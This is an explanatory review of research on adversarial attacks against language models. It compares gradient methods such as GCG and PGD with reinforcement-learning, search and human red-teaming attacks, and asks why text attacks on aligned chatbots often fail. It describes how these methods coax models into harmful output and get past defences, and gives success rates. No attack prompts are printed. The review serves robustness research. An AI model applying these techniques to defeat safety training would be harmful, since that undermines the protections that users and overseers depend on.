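Rounding the optimised vectors to the nearest tokens rarely preserves their effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the rounding error was often larger than the attack could tolerate. Some methods therefore round at every step instead of only at the end. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes one such method for improving ordinary prompts.

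### Missed texts and vulnerable images

In 2023, gradient attacks on text often failed against chatbots. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two attacks meant to make three language models produce toxic words: ARCA, which swaps tokens, and GBDA, which uses a continuous relaxation. When the attacker's text came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

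To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests that were certain to have a solution. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short texts per test and looked for rare outputs. The attacks then had to find any text that produced the same output. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

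The tests show that a failed gradient attack on text is poor evidence of robustness, much as it is when a defence masks its gradients. They do not show that brute force is generally the better attack, since it solved every test only because the researchers had used it to create them.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked multimodal models, which convert images into vectors and pass them to the language model alongside the vectors for the text. PGD on the pixels succeeded every time on all four models tested, with average Euclidean distances from the original images between 0.86 and 3.91. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) cites another study from that year that found multimodal models vulnerable to altered images.

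Two of the multimodal systems, Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, were built on Vicuna, the model that had mostly resisted the text attacks. The attacker's aim was also the same, to make the response begin with particular toxic words. So neither the objective nor an impossibly rough loss surface can explain why the text attacks failed. But the comparison between image and text attacks is not perfectly controlled, because an image gives the attacker thousands of values to adjust, compared with at most 30 tokens in the text attacks, and passes through extra layers before it reaches the language model.

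Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text optimisers might achieve the same control over models that accept only text. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), which introduced ARCA, had already called for better discrete optimisers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) suggested that such optimisers would make language model security more like computer vision security.

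### Reinforcement learning, search and human testers

Two years later, a team that included three of the same researchers still preferred other methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

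Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposed texts and was trained on scores based on the target's responses. This attack also used gradients, but with respect to the second model's weights, so the attacker didn't need access to the target's weights. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth attack was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

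The researchers call gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three. Their experiments offer little direct support for that ranking, because they ran GCG against only one defence, a protective instruction added to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best, so their recommendation is based more on experience than on a measured comparison.

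The original GCG method reportedly takes about 256,000 queries to the model to optimise one short piece of text, whereas PGD attacks on images often need fewer than 100 gradient steps.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time. A typical person may still do worse than the search, because the group succeeds if any one member does. If 500 people each had a 1% chance of success, at least one of them would succeed 99.3% of the time.

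Other researchers reached similar conclusions from the published evidence. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe discrete optimisation against language models as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that automated attacks typically succeed much less than 100% of the time even on undefended language models. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack must be faulty, because the attacker could substitute a picture of something else. This standard check does not work for language models, because unlimited attacks on them routinely fail.

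### Gradients with a precise objective

Gradients look more useful when the attacker's goal is a number that the model computes exactly. *Claudini* (2026) compared attacks that had equal computing budgets and had to produce randomly chosen outputs. It measured an average loss, where lower is better, of 4.43 for GCG, 4.44 for a version of PGD that uses a continuous relaxation, and 13.58 for a gradient-free beam search. According to the paper, a method can rank poorly on this task and still work well elsewhere. Beam search builds a text from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which may be a handicap when the required output is random.

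Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found a much smaller advantage on a harmless task. They searched for texts that strongly activate individual features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to learn what those features represent. GCG beat beam search on 56.4% of 486 features. GCG tended to do better on features in the early layers, and beam search on features in the last layers. A method that combined the two beat GCG on 70.4% of features and beam search on 84.0%.

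Cardoso and colleagues also measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of a swap. For 50 features, they revisited earlier searches and tested new swaps from the gradient's shortlist. Swaps near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those further down, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher helped more often.

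The gradient is therefore better at shortlisting tokens from the vocabulary than at ranking the tokens on the shortlist. It also gave low ranks to many tokens that improved the result when swapped in and to which the model assigned high probability. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

Gradients can guide the choice of token very well when each guess is easy to check. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reconstructs a text from a model's internal state, one token at a time. Using the gradient to decide which tokens to try first tends to find the right one in far fewer attempts. This is an easier problem than most attacks, because the earlier tokens are already known and only the correct token matches the internal state.

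### Roughness, discreteness or the objective?

Discreteness is the best-supported explanation, mainly because PGD succeeded so easily once the attacker could change an image instead of text. A poorly chosen objective is a separate difficulty. Rando and colleagues note that no formal loss function measures whether a response is harmful, so attackers optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the response begins by agreeing to the request. A text can achieve a low loss on the substitute and still fail to produce a harmful response, just as a model can still label an altered image correctly when its loss is high.

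Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show that GCG's measured success rate depends heavily on how responses are scored. On a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate was 93.3% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 62.6% when another language model judged whether the response was harmful.

They also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse swap to escape local minima. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% by the first measure but made no clear difference by the second. Even the first gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

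The preference for reinforcement learning and human testers fits this explanation, since both respond to what the model actually writes. But both also change whole sentences at once and draw on knowledge of language, so their success does not show how much of GCG's weakness comes from its objective.

The evidence for roughness is weaker. Tan and colleagues found that GCG's success rate, as judged by the second language model, fell from 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that larger models have more complex loss surfaces, but they did not measure the surfaces. The three models also come from different companies, which trained them differently, so size may not be the cause.

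There is better evidence that searches over tokens get stuck in local optima. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the typical gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the strongest activation known from real text. GCG samples its candidates at random, so each run can end at a different local optimum.

Such traps can occur even on a loss surface with few ripples. Suppose the loss is 1 for the current text, 2 after either of two swaps, and 0 after both. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will make neither swap. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether favouring more natural text would smooth the search, but the stronger they made this preference, the worse GCG did.

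Studies of ordinary prompts also suggest that the effect of wording is only partly irregular. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts for everyday tasks, cites evidence that formatting changes alone can greatly alter a model's accuracy. But it also reports that instructions with similar meanings tend to perform similarly, though how similarly varies by task. These studies compare whole prompts, so they do not show how fast the gradient changes around any one token's vector.
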